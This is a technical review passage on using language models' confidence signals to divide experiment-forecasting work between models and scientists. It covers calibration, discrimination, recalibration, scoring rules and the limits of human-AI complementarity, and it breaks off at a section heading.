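# Dividing research work between scientists and language models by the models' confidence

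## The proposal and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. That text usually includes more scientific papers than a person could read in a lifetime, so researchers have asked whether such a model can predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Good predictions could help a laboratory choose its experiments. On some tests, the models now predict better than specialists in the field. One proposal is to use the model's confidence to decide which predictions a scientist should leave to the model and which she should make herself.

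Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, argue for teams of human experts and models in neuroscience. They built BrainBench, a test in which models and experts try to tell the real abstract of a published study from a copy with altered results. The models averaged 81.4% correct and the experts 63.4%. Luo and colleagues favour teams even though the models scored higher, because the models were right more often when their confidence was high, and the questions that were hard for the models were mostly different from those that were hard for the experts. These two ingredients, they write, "allow systems that combine human and machine judgements to outperform either alone". The preprint called the models "teammates", which must convey to human scientists how certain each prediction is; the journal version called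 them "tools".

A team needs both the model's confidence and a difference between the model's errors and the expert's. The model's confidence helps the team identify the questions on which to consult someone else, and the difference in errors makes it likely that the expert can answer those questions better. If the model were unsure only where experts also guess, a laboratory would know which predictions to distrust but would have nobody who could improve on them.

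The BrainBench study measured what a team would need, and a companion paper, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), tested the teams themselves. The companion paper repeats the two conditions and adds that a member who is never wrong does not need a team. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues expected that a human could add little to a vastly superior model, so they left out the strongest models on BrainBench and used questions on which the gap between models and experts was smaller. The proposal therefore applies to partners of roughly comparable ability, and it could stop applying in a field where models become far better than experts.

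### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is any number that indicates how sure a model or a person is of an answer. Calling a model "confident" means only that this number is high. A model can state the number in words, as in "90% sure", or a researcher can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Luo and colleagues computed it from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They took whichever of two abstracts had the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence. The human experts indicated their confidence with a slider.

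Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of fifty predictions about how cell cultures will respond to a drug, and assays confirm forty of them, the model is calibrated at that level.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that predicts which gene deletions will kill a yeast cell discriminates well if it is more confident in the predictions that experiments confirm than in those they refute. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) notes that psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity and that forecasters also call it resolution.

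A model can have good calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without good calibration. If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions and attaches "80%" to every one, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for dividing the work because it doesn't distinguish the 20 errors from the correct predictions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn of this case in *CALIBER*, a paper on training models to report confidence. Another model might say "99%" on questions where it is right 95% of the time and "90%" on questions where it is right little more than half the time. Both numbers are too high, the second by a wide margin, but they still separate the questions it usually gets right from those it often gets wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) holds that poor calibration leads people to misread a confidence score, while a score with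 zero discrimination gives them no information.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a laboratory has past questions with known answers, it can often correct the model's calibration afterwards by replacing "90%" with the share of answers given at that confidence that were right. Improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training, according to Li and Steyvers. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect when deciding which questions should go to the model and which to scientists.

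The literature does not keep the terms "calibration" and "discrimination" separate. In the central paper, Luo and colleagues call their models "well calibrated" after ranking the questions by confidence, sorting them into 20 bins and fitting a line to the accuracy in each bin. The line sloped upwards, but this shows only that accuracy rises with confidence, which is evidence of discrimination. Their measure of confidence is a difference in perplexity, not a percentage, so it cannot be checked against the share of correct answers. Yáñez and colleagues use "calibrated" in the same loose sense. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives a stricter standard, under which a perfectly calibrated system's accuracy equals its confidence at every level, so a graph of one against the other falls on the diagonal. A model that assigns 99% confidence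 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 90% to answers that are right 55% of the time, has a rising line but is severely overconfident.

The proposal still holds after this correction, because sorting questions by confidence depends mainly on discrimination. When a paper on teams of scientists and models uses the word "calibrated", readers should still check which property was measured, particularly before comparing a model's "90%" with a colleague's.

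### Error diversity and what counts as success

Error diversity is the degree to which the team's members get different questions wrong. A model and an electrophysiologist have it if the model mostly misjudges experiments on whole animals and she mostly misjudges experiments on single ion channels. Luo and colleagues looked for it by correlating how difficult different test-takers found the BrainBench questions. The correlation averaged 0.75 between one model and another, and 0.15 between a model and the experts. By this measure, adding a human to a model gives much more error diversity than adding a second model. The 0.15 probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the experts gave only 1,011 answers to 200 questions. About five answers per question give a noisy measure of difficulty, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

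Complementarity means that a team performs better than either member alone. If a model correctly predicts 80 of 100 assay results, a biochemist predicts 70, and the two together predict 85, the team shows complementarity. Augmentation means that the team performs better than the human alone. If the same pair predicted 76 correctly, the team would show augmentation because it got six more right than the biochemist alone, but the laboratory would do better to use the model alone.

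Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) make the same distinction in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of experiments on human–AI teams, and call complementarity "synergy". They note that many studies measure only augmentation. Augmentation is a reasonable target where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But most people who talk about the promise of such teams mean complementarity, because otherwise one would just use whichever member is better. The BrainBench study's proposal is a claim about complementarity, so evidence of augmentation does not establish it.

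Luo and colleagues use "complementary" differently from the previous paragraphs. When they say that effective team members are "diverse or complementary", they mean error diversity, which is a condition for success. In the previous paragraphs, complementarity means the success itself, which a pair can fail to achieve even with plenty of error diversity.

### Three ways to share a prediction

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe three basic workflows from which most human–AI teams derive. An invented example shows how they differ. A laboratory plans to silence a group of neurons in the hippocampus of mice and wants to predict whether the mice will take longer to relearn a maze. The model predicts with 90% confidence that they will, while the laboratory's neuroscientist predicts with 60% confidence that they won't.

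Combination merges the two judgments by a fixed statistical rule. Suppose both numbers are calibrated, the two members err independently, and yes and no were equally likely to begin with. The model's judgment then gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and hers gives odds of 4 to 6. Multiplying them gives 36 to 6, so the team's answer is yes with a confidence of about 86%. Her doubt lowers the confidence from 90% but doesn't change the answer. If she had been 95% sure of no, the team's answer would have been no. Astronomers have used combination to identify supernovae, merging volunteers' classifications with those of an image-recognition program.

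Delegation assigns each question to one member. The laboratory might decide beforehand that the model makes every prediction on which its confidence is at least 85%. The answer to the maze question is then yes, and nobody asks the neuroscientist. If the model's confidence had been 65%, the question would have gone to her and the answer would have been no. Computer scientists call methods that derive such a rule from data "learning to defer". Online platforms moderate content this way, with a model removing what is plainly prohibited and people judging the ambiguous cases. Delegation saves a laboratory time because the expert sees only some of the questions, whereas combination needs her judgment on all of them.

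Advice leaves the decision with a person. The neuroscientist sees the model's "yes, 90%" and may switch to yes, or she may stay with no because she knows something the model had no access to, for instance that this strain of mice hardly learns the maze in the first place. Nalisnick and colleagues call this workflow AI assistance and describe it as by far the most popular of the three. A radiologist who consults a program's reading of a scan is working this way. The outcome depends on how well the person judges when to defer to the model, which no formula determines.

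### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the results of delegation depend on the confidence signal. A model answers 100 prediction questions and gets 80 right. It gives 60 of its answers with high confidence and 40 with low confidence. An expert gets 70% right on any group of these questions.

| Model's confidence | Questions | Model gets right | Expert would get right |
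|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| Low | 40 | 23 | 28 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The laboratory keeps the model's 60 confident answers and gives the other 40 questions to the expert. The model gets 57 of its 60 right and the expert gets 28 of her 40, for a total of 85, compared with 80 for the model alone and 70 for the expert alone. The handover works because the model is right on 95% of the first group but only 57.5% of the second, and the expert's 70% accuracy falls between the two. Li and Steyvers derive the general rule that an expert of constant accuracy should take every question the model is less likely than she is to get right, and leave the rest to the model.

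If the model's confidence carries no information, the model still marks 60 answers as confident and 40 as unsure, but it is right on 80% of each group. It gets 48 of the 60 right, the expert again gets 28 of the 40, and the total falls to 76. The laboratory has moved 40 questions from the model, which is right 80% of the time, to the expert, who is right 70% of the time. The team still does better than the expert alone, so a study that compared it only with her would report a success.

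The generous assumption that the expert gets 70% of *any* group right represents error diversity. If she also finds the 40 questions the model is unsure about hard and gets only 22 of them right, the total is 79, one below the model alone, even though the confidence signal is as good as before.

Calibration matters when someone has to set the threshold. Suppose the model labels its two groups "99%" and "90%". An expert who trusts these labels will compare 90% with her own 70% and take on none of the work, so the team's accuracy stays at 80%. A laboratory that had checked the labels against past results would know that the model is right only 57.5% of the time in the "90%" group. It would give that group to the expert and raise the team's accuracy to 85%.

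The most accurate model also may not make the best partner. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but its confidence carries no information, the best possible score in this arrangement is 83, reached by never handing a question over. The less accurate model, whose confidence is informative, reaches 85. Li and Steyvers call such a reversal an inversion scenario, and report that it also occurred in an experiment in which 110 people judged, with a model's advice, which colour of dot was most numerous on a screen. That task is very different from forecasting experiments, but the same reasoning applies to both.

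In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that the best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. This policy is close to the one in the example and combines delegation with advice. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they put in less effort when they saw a confident one. An expert's 70% may therefore change once she sees the model's answer.

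## Getting a confidence signal from a model and checking it

A language model's answer doesn't come with a confidence estimate, so a laboratory has to obtain one. It can read the probabilities the model assigns to words, ask the model the same question many times, ask it how sure it is, or train a classifier on its internal activations. The choice depends partly on how much access the laboratory has to the model.

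### Reading the model's probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A researcher who gives the model a question with lettered options can read off the probability of each letter at the point where the answer comes next. If the options have scores $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the model's confidence in option $i$ is

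$$c_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, called the temperature, is 1 by default, and raising it makes the probabilities less extreme. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They needed a temperature of 3.3 to match its confidence to its accuracy. At that setting, a raw confidence of 99% becomes about 80%, so the raw confidence was much too high.

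Perplexity uses the same probabilities, but over a whole text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A researcher can forecast an experiment the way Luo and colleagues scored BrainBench, by writing two versions of the result that differ only in the outcome, running the model once over each, and comparing their perplexity. The rest of the wording has to match because rare terms and clumsy phrasing also raise perplexity. If the two outcomes take different sentences to describe, part of the difference in perplexity comes from style.

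Both methods take little computation, since the model only has to process a text or produce one letter. But the laboratory needs access to the model's probabilities. It can compute them for any model it can download, but many commercial services withhold them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had to drop part of their analysis for OpenAI's o1-preview for this reason.

Chat tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* that it tends to leave models overconfident. A likely reason is that chat tuning rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and the reward for a good answer is usually the same whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%. The raw model is instead trained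 to match how often each word comes next in real text, which ties its probabilities to frequencies. Where a developer also publishes the raw version, a laboratory can test both on the same past questions.

### Repeated samples and stated confidence

Repeated sampling requires only the model's answers. A researcher asks the model the same question twenty times, with random word choice switched on, and counts how often each prediction comes up. If 17 of the 20 runs predict that a drug will slow the growth of a tumour cell line, the confidence is 85%. This takes twenty times as much computation as a single answer, which is a lot for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* also points out that agreement measures the model's confidence in its own answer, which can be high even when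 the answer is wrong. If the papers it learned from repeat an effect that never replicated, all twenty runs may predict the effect.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes a few extra words and works with any model. For many widely used models, it is the only confidence signal available. The numbers tend to be too high. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* reports that all five models tested overestimated their chance of being right, by between 20% and 60%. The numbers also depend on irrelevant parts of the prompt. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different race, gender and age, and the stated confidence shifted along stereotyped lines.

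Stated confidence may not even be an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), another paper by the lead author of the latitude study, tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well the first-stage confidence predicted whether the answer was right, and how well it predicted whether the model gave it to the user. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

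In four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would keep its answer better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over all the models and question sets. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. Kumaran also removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but its AUROC for correctness was about 0.5.

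On one exam-style question set, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, so no threshold could separate most of its answers from one another.

These results favour token probabilities, but only for models that answer directly. In models that reason first, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. A reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final letter captures little of it. Most of the strongest current models reason before they answer, so a laboratory should test stated confidence and repeated sampling on them before rejecting either.

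### A classifier on the model's internal states

A model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, between reading a question and writing an answer. A researcher can record these states for questions with known answers and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. She needs access to the model's internal states and enough questions with known answers. The trained classifier uses almost no compute per prediction.

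A classifier trained on a model's internal states doesn't necessarily give a better confidence signal than the model's outputs. Kumaran trained one on Gemma 4, and its AUROC for correctness levelled off at about 0.66, roughly what stated confidence and token probabilities achieved together. A classifier trained on the same states to predict whether the model would later keep its answer reached about 0.94.

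Igoe and colleagues replaced the part of a model that outputs words with one that outputs a single probability, then retrained the whole model rather than just a small add-on. This produced the most accurate forecaster in their study, but it required 32,000 labelled hypotheses from each of three fields and a cluster of specialised processors. A single laboratory is unlikely to have that much labelled data or computing hardware.

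### Measuring a signal on ten predictions

To check a signal, a laboratory needs past questions with known answers. Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer to question $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The researcher sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

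$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The AUROC measures discrimination. It compares each of the $n_1$ right answers with each of the $n_0$ wrong ones, and counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

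The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose two models each make ten predictions and get eight right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.8 every time. Model B gives 0.99 on the eight it gets right and 0.9 on the two it gets wrong.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
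| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 0.188 | 1.0 | 0.162 |

Model A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Model B is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.188 (0.8 × 0.01 for the right answers plus 0.2 × 0.9 for the wrong ones), but it gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. Only B's confidence can divide the work, because a threshold of 0.95 would keep the eight right predictions and pass the two wrong ones to a scientist. The laboratory can't find that threshold from the confidence values alone, so it has to learn it from past results.

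The Brier scores are almost equal, so a laboratory that chose a model by Brier score would have no reason to prefer B and might well pick A. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, so it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, which makes it 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. Model A's reliability and resolution are both 0. Model B has a reliability of 0.162 and a resolution of 0.16, which nearly cancel in the Brier score. The Brier score is a fair overall measure of a forecaster, but it hides the models' difference in discrimination, which matters most for sharing work.

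A weakness of ECE is that it depends on where the bins begin and end. If confidences of 0.9 and 0.99 fall into one bin, Model B's ECE drops from 0.188 to 0.172, though the model hasn't changed. Igoe and colleagues report a smoothed version of the measure to avoid this.

### Recalibrating on past cases

The simplest recalibration replaces each confidence number with the share of answers at that confidence level that were right. It would turn Model B's 0.99 into 1 and its 0.9 into 0, but ten cases are far too few for this. A signal unrelated to correctness would still rank the two errors below all eight right answers once in 45 tries on average, and a laboratory that tries several models and prompts is more likely to see such a result by chance. Even 50 past cases at one confidence level leave a good deal of doubt. If the true accuracy at that level is 70%, the observed share of right answers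 will usually fall between about 57% and 83%.

With limited data it is safer to fit a smooth curve to all the past cases at once. Raising the temperature $T$ is one way, with a single number to fit. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{logit}(\hat{p}) = a\cdot\text{logit}(p) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $\hat{p}$ is the corrected one. $a$ makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and $b$ moves them all up or down. If $a$ is positive, the correction keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC when applied to confidence in answers already given.

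For forecasts of yes-or-no questions, however, recalibration can change both the answers and the choice of which ones to hand to a scientist. Suppose a model gives two hypotheses probabilities of 10% and 40%, so it predicts "no" for both, with 90% and 60% confidence. If past cases show that its probabilities run too low, a correction with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.35$ raises them to 30% and 72%. The predictions are now "no" with 70% confidence and "yes" with 72%. The order of the probabilities is unchanged, but the second prediction has reversed and the first is now the less certain of the two.

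### Training a model to give honest probabilities

Recalibration corrects a model's numbers from outside. Developers can also train the model itself to give better ones, by rewarding it according to a proper scoring rule. This is a score that a forecaster can expect to do best on by stating the probability it actually assigns. The Brier score is one. If a hypothesis has a probability $q$ of being true and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

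$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The average penalty is smallest when $p = q$. With $q = 0.7$, it is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, stating 0.7 would give an average of 0.42 and stating 1 only 0.30, so training would push the model to exaggerate its confidence.

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, from MIT News, describes Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, a method that trains a model to give a calibrated confidence with each answer. It reports that the training did not reduce performance. Most work on this kind of training has used mathematics and factual questions, but in October 2026 Igoe and colleagues, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, applied it to forecasting the results of experiments.

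EDB-Bio is a test built from published data, with 96,000 training hypotheses in three areas of biology. The three kinds of hypothesis are that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells, that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow, and that a variant in human DNA is linked to a trait. For each hypothesis, the model is given up to 16 earlier results, ranging from closely related to irrelevant, and estimates the probability that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis. Half or very nearly half of the hypotheses in each area have support, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

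Two leading models did worse than that. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288. Their forecasts contained information, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but the probabilities were consistently too low. The paper calls this underconfidence, meaning too little confidence that the hypothesis is true, rather than probabilities close to 50%.

The team then trained several versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same kind of question, and called them all Ibis0. They used the Brier score as the reward for the versions that state a probability, and trained the classifier version on cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule. The table gives averages over the three areas. Its last column gives the Brier score on half of the test cases after Platt scaling fitted on the other half.

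| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained, answering directly | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, retrained as a classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

Training improved both calibration and discrimination. But much of the lead over the strongest general models came from their badly scaled probabilities, which a laboratory can fix without training a model. Platt scaling reduced Claude Opus 5's gap from 0.084 to less than 0.01 when compared with the version of Ibis0 that states its probability. The classifier kept a clearer lead. A laboratory with a few hundred past results could probably get most of the benefit by recalibrating a good general model, but a laboratory with no past results in its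 field could neither recalibrate nor train one.

The AUROCs in this table also measure something different from those in Kumaran's experiment. Li and Steyvers warn that the usual AUROC in machine learning shows how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones (here, supported and unsupported hypotheses). A team that wants to divide work should first turn each forecast into an answer with a confidence, so that 10% becomes "no, 90% sure", and then compute the AUROC for how well those confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

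Training and test questions overlapped. For the DNA variants, 53% of the held-out results had appeared as evidence in training or validation questions. Removing the overlapping questions changed the Ibis0 models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap does not explain the gains. The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether biologists would add anything to the model's forecasts.

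### How confidence moves when new evidence arrives

A scientist will often show the model a new result, or her own view, and ask again. A confidence signal that was good on the first answer may not be good on the next. Igoe and colleagues tested this by revealing the earlier results one at a time and recording the model's probability after each. On average, supporting results raised every model's probability and refuting results lowered it, but the models did less well on the size of the changes.

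The team checked whether the model changed its odds by the right amount by comparing each change with how the hypotheses turned out. If a result moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, hypotheses with that change should have about four times the odds of being true as hypotheses whose forecast started at the same place and barely moved. The team summarised the match as a slope, where 1 means the changes are the right size and anything lower means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13, so when it multiplied its odds by ten, the evidence justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. The version of Ibis0 that states its probability came closest to 1, at 0.89, and the two leading general models fell between it and Qwen3.

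Random variation in stated probabilities makes scores on this measure somewhat worse than they should be. The classifier version of Ibis0 has no such variation, but its slope was still only 0.41. It also gave extra weight to results it saw early, though the order was random. The best forecaster in the study was therefore not the best at revising forecasts, and a laboratory that plans to give a model results as they come in should test its revisions separately.

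Kumaran and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern when the new information was somebody else's opinion. After Gemma 3 12B chose a latitude, they gave it a second prompt in which another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. They had invented the other model, so they could set both its accuracy and its answer. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer, and compared its new confidence with the value given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

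When Gemma saw neither its first answer nor the other model's opinion, its average confidence was almost exactly right. When it could see its first answer, its confidence was too high by 0.21, though it had learned nothing new. When the answer was hidden and the other model disagreed, its confidence in its first choice was too low by 0.30. Disagreement moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, and agreement only about 1.1 times as far. Because the same model was overconfident in one situation and underconfident in another, no single correction could have fixed both. The 2026 journal version of the study reports both tendencies on reasoning tasks as well as simple factual questions. The models it tested are now old, but Igoe and colleagues measured overreaction in 2026 models, which suggests that the problem persists.

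A laboratory can avoid much of this by recording the model's confidence with its first answer, before anyone argues with it. This also keeps the scientist's opinion from being counted twice, as it would be if the model lowered its confidence because she disagreed and the team then combined that lower number with hers.

### Using a signal in another field

A laboratory that checks a model's confidence in one branch of biology may get no warning that the model is poorly calibrated in another. On the DNA variants in EDB-Bio, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.202, comfortably better than a constant 50% would get, and a smoothed calibration error of 0.08. On the drug experiments, answering in the same format, it had a Brier score of 0.338 and a smoothed calibration error of 0.33. Its AUROC was also lower on the drug experiments, at 0.69 compared with 0.76.

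Training doesn't remove the problem. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. It kept 58–86% of the improvement in calibration from full training, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. It had learned the right scale for its probabilities, but not which hypotheses in the new area were likely. On the drug experiments and the DNA variants, it did no better than answering 50% every time.

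Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. Real experiments are rarely so balanced. In the drug data, only about 9% of measurements showed a significant effect. If a model has learned a base rate of 50% and the true rate is 9%, evidence that leads it to forecast 90% should instead lead to a forecast of about 47%.

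Xu and colleagues found that models are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, and that models' confidence responds less to difficulty than people's does. When a laboratory moves to a harder field, the model's accuracy may therefore fall a long way while its confidence hardly changes. Missing information can have a similar effect. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, 2026) reports overconfidence on medical questions that leave out clinical details. Before setting a threshold in a new field, a laboratory needs known results from that field, with about the same share of positive findings and the same gaps in background information as the questions it will give the model.

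## Checking in advance whether a team can beat its better member

Suppose a model answers 80% of a laboratory's yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert answers 70% correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the questions. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either member gives it, could then reach 94%. If the expert instead misses every question the model misses, she can't correct any of its errors, and even a perfect selector would stay at 80%.

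| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Expert misses all that the model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 10 |
| Only the expert right | 14 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |
| Ceiling for the team | 94 | 80 |

The team's room for improvement over the model is the share of questions that only the expert gets right, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the opportunity. It shrinks as the members' errors overlap. If the error rates are $e_H$ for the human and $e_M$ for the model, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

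$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

The second term is the excess joint error, the part of the overlap that chance doesn't explain. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 adds 5.5 percentage points to the 6% and lowers the ceiling to 88.5%.

A large accuracy gap also makes it harder for the team to benefit from the cases where its weaker member is right. With independent errors, the 80% model and the 70% expert disagree on 38 questions in 100, and the model is right on 24 of them. To side with the expert, the team needs evidence favouring her by more than 24 to 14, or about 1.7 to 1. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would be right in 28.5 of 32 disagreements, and the evidence would have to be stronger than 8 to 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a person who takes advice from an AI but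 ignores how much of their information overlaps. Together they can beat the better of the two only if the AI is strong enough to help her but not strong enough to replace her, and more overlap narrows that range.

Teams usually rely on confidence to decide when to side with the expert. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where confidence helped little. The study compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with participants recruited online, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. The participants were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with the roughly 15% that independent errors would give. Picking the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored about 78%. Passing questions to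 people according to confidence scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions in 952, because the model's confidence was much the same on its right and wrong answers. Specialists would probably have been right on more of the questions the model missed, but the team would still have needed a better way to tell when to use their answers.

### How much of the opportunity confidence can recover

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, look for a limit on what any rule could achieve. They use signal detection theory, a standard model of judgment from psychology. Each member receives evidence in the form of a single number, which follows a bell curve with a higher average when the true answer is yes than when it is no. The member answers yes if the number is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further the number is from the cut-off. The distance between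 the two averages, divided by the spread of the curve, is called $d$.

Their main result is that some rule using only the two members' answers and confidences can beat the better member if and only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. For equally accurate members who do little better than chance, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy. With $K$ possible answers instead of two, it is divided by $\sqrt{K-1}$. This limit doesn't apply to discussions in which the members come up with new answers.

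The threshold's numerical value is unreliable. In the paper's explanation it is 0.8 for two members with 80% accuracy, but the formula gives 3.2, which rules out nothing because no correlation exceeds 1. The published proofs are only sketches. The claim that a team above the threshold cannot beat its better member also fails when the members are equally accurate, since pooling two pieces of evidence beats using one whenever their noise is not identical. The gain may be tiny, though. Two members who are each right 75% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.8, can gain only about 0.2 percentage points.

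The data support the general pattern. Guo and colleagues formed 4,000 pairs of people and image-recognition models. Pairs with a correlation below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and the others gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Signal detection theory also gives the best possible team accuracy directly. If $r$ is the correlation between the noise in the members' evidence, the team's $d$ is

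$$d_{\text{team}}^2 = \frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2r\,d_H d_M}{1-r^2}$$

and, with an unbiased cut-off and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, its accuracy is $\Phi(d_{\text{team}}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 80% model and the 70% expert, this gives:

| Correlation of the noise | Ceiling with a perfect selector | Best accuracy from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
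| 0 | 94% | 83.9% |
| 0.3 | 90.9% | 81.3% |
| 0.62 | 86.8% | 80.0% |

Even with independent errors, the team recovers only about 4 of the 14 points of opportunity. When the correlation is 0.62, the ratio of the expert's $d$ to the model's, her evidence is a noisier copy of the model's. She is still right on about 7 questions in 100 that the model gets wrong, but neither member's confidence helps to identify them. With a 95% model and independent errors, the best team would reach 95.8%.

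These figures are optimistic about confidence, because $d$ determines both accuracy and discrimination. The theory therefore cannot describe a model that is usually right but gives every answer the same confidence, and a team with such a model would do worse than the table shows. The figures also hold only if the rule's designer knows both values of $d$ and the correlation.

### Calibration alone guarantees nothing

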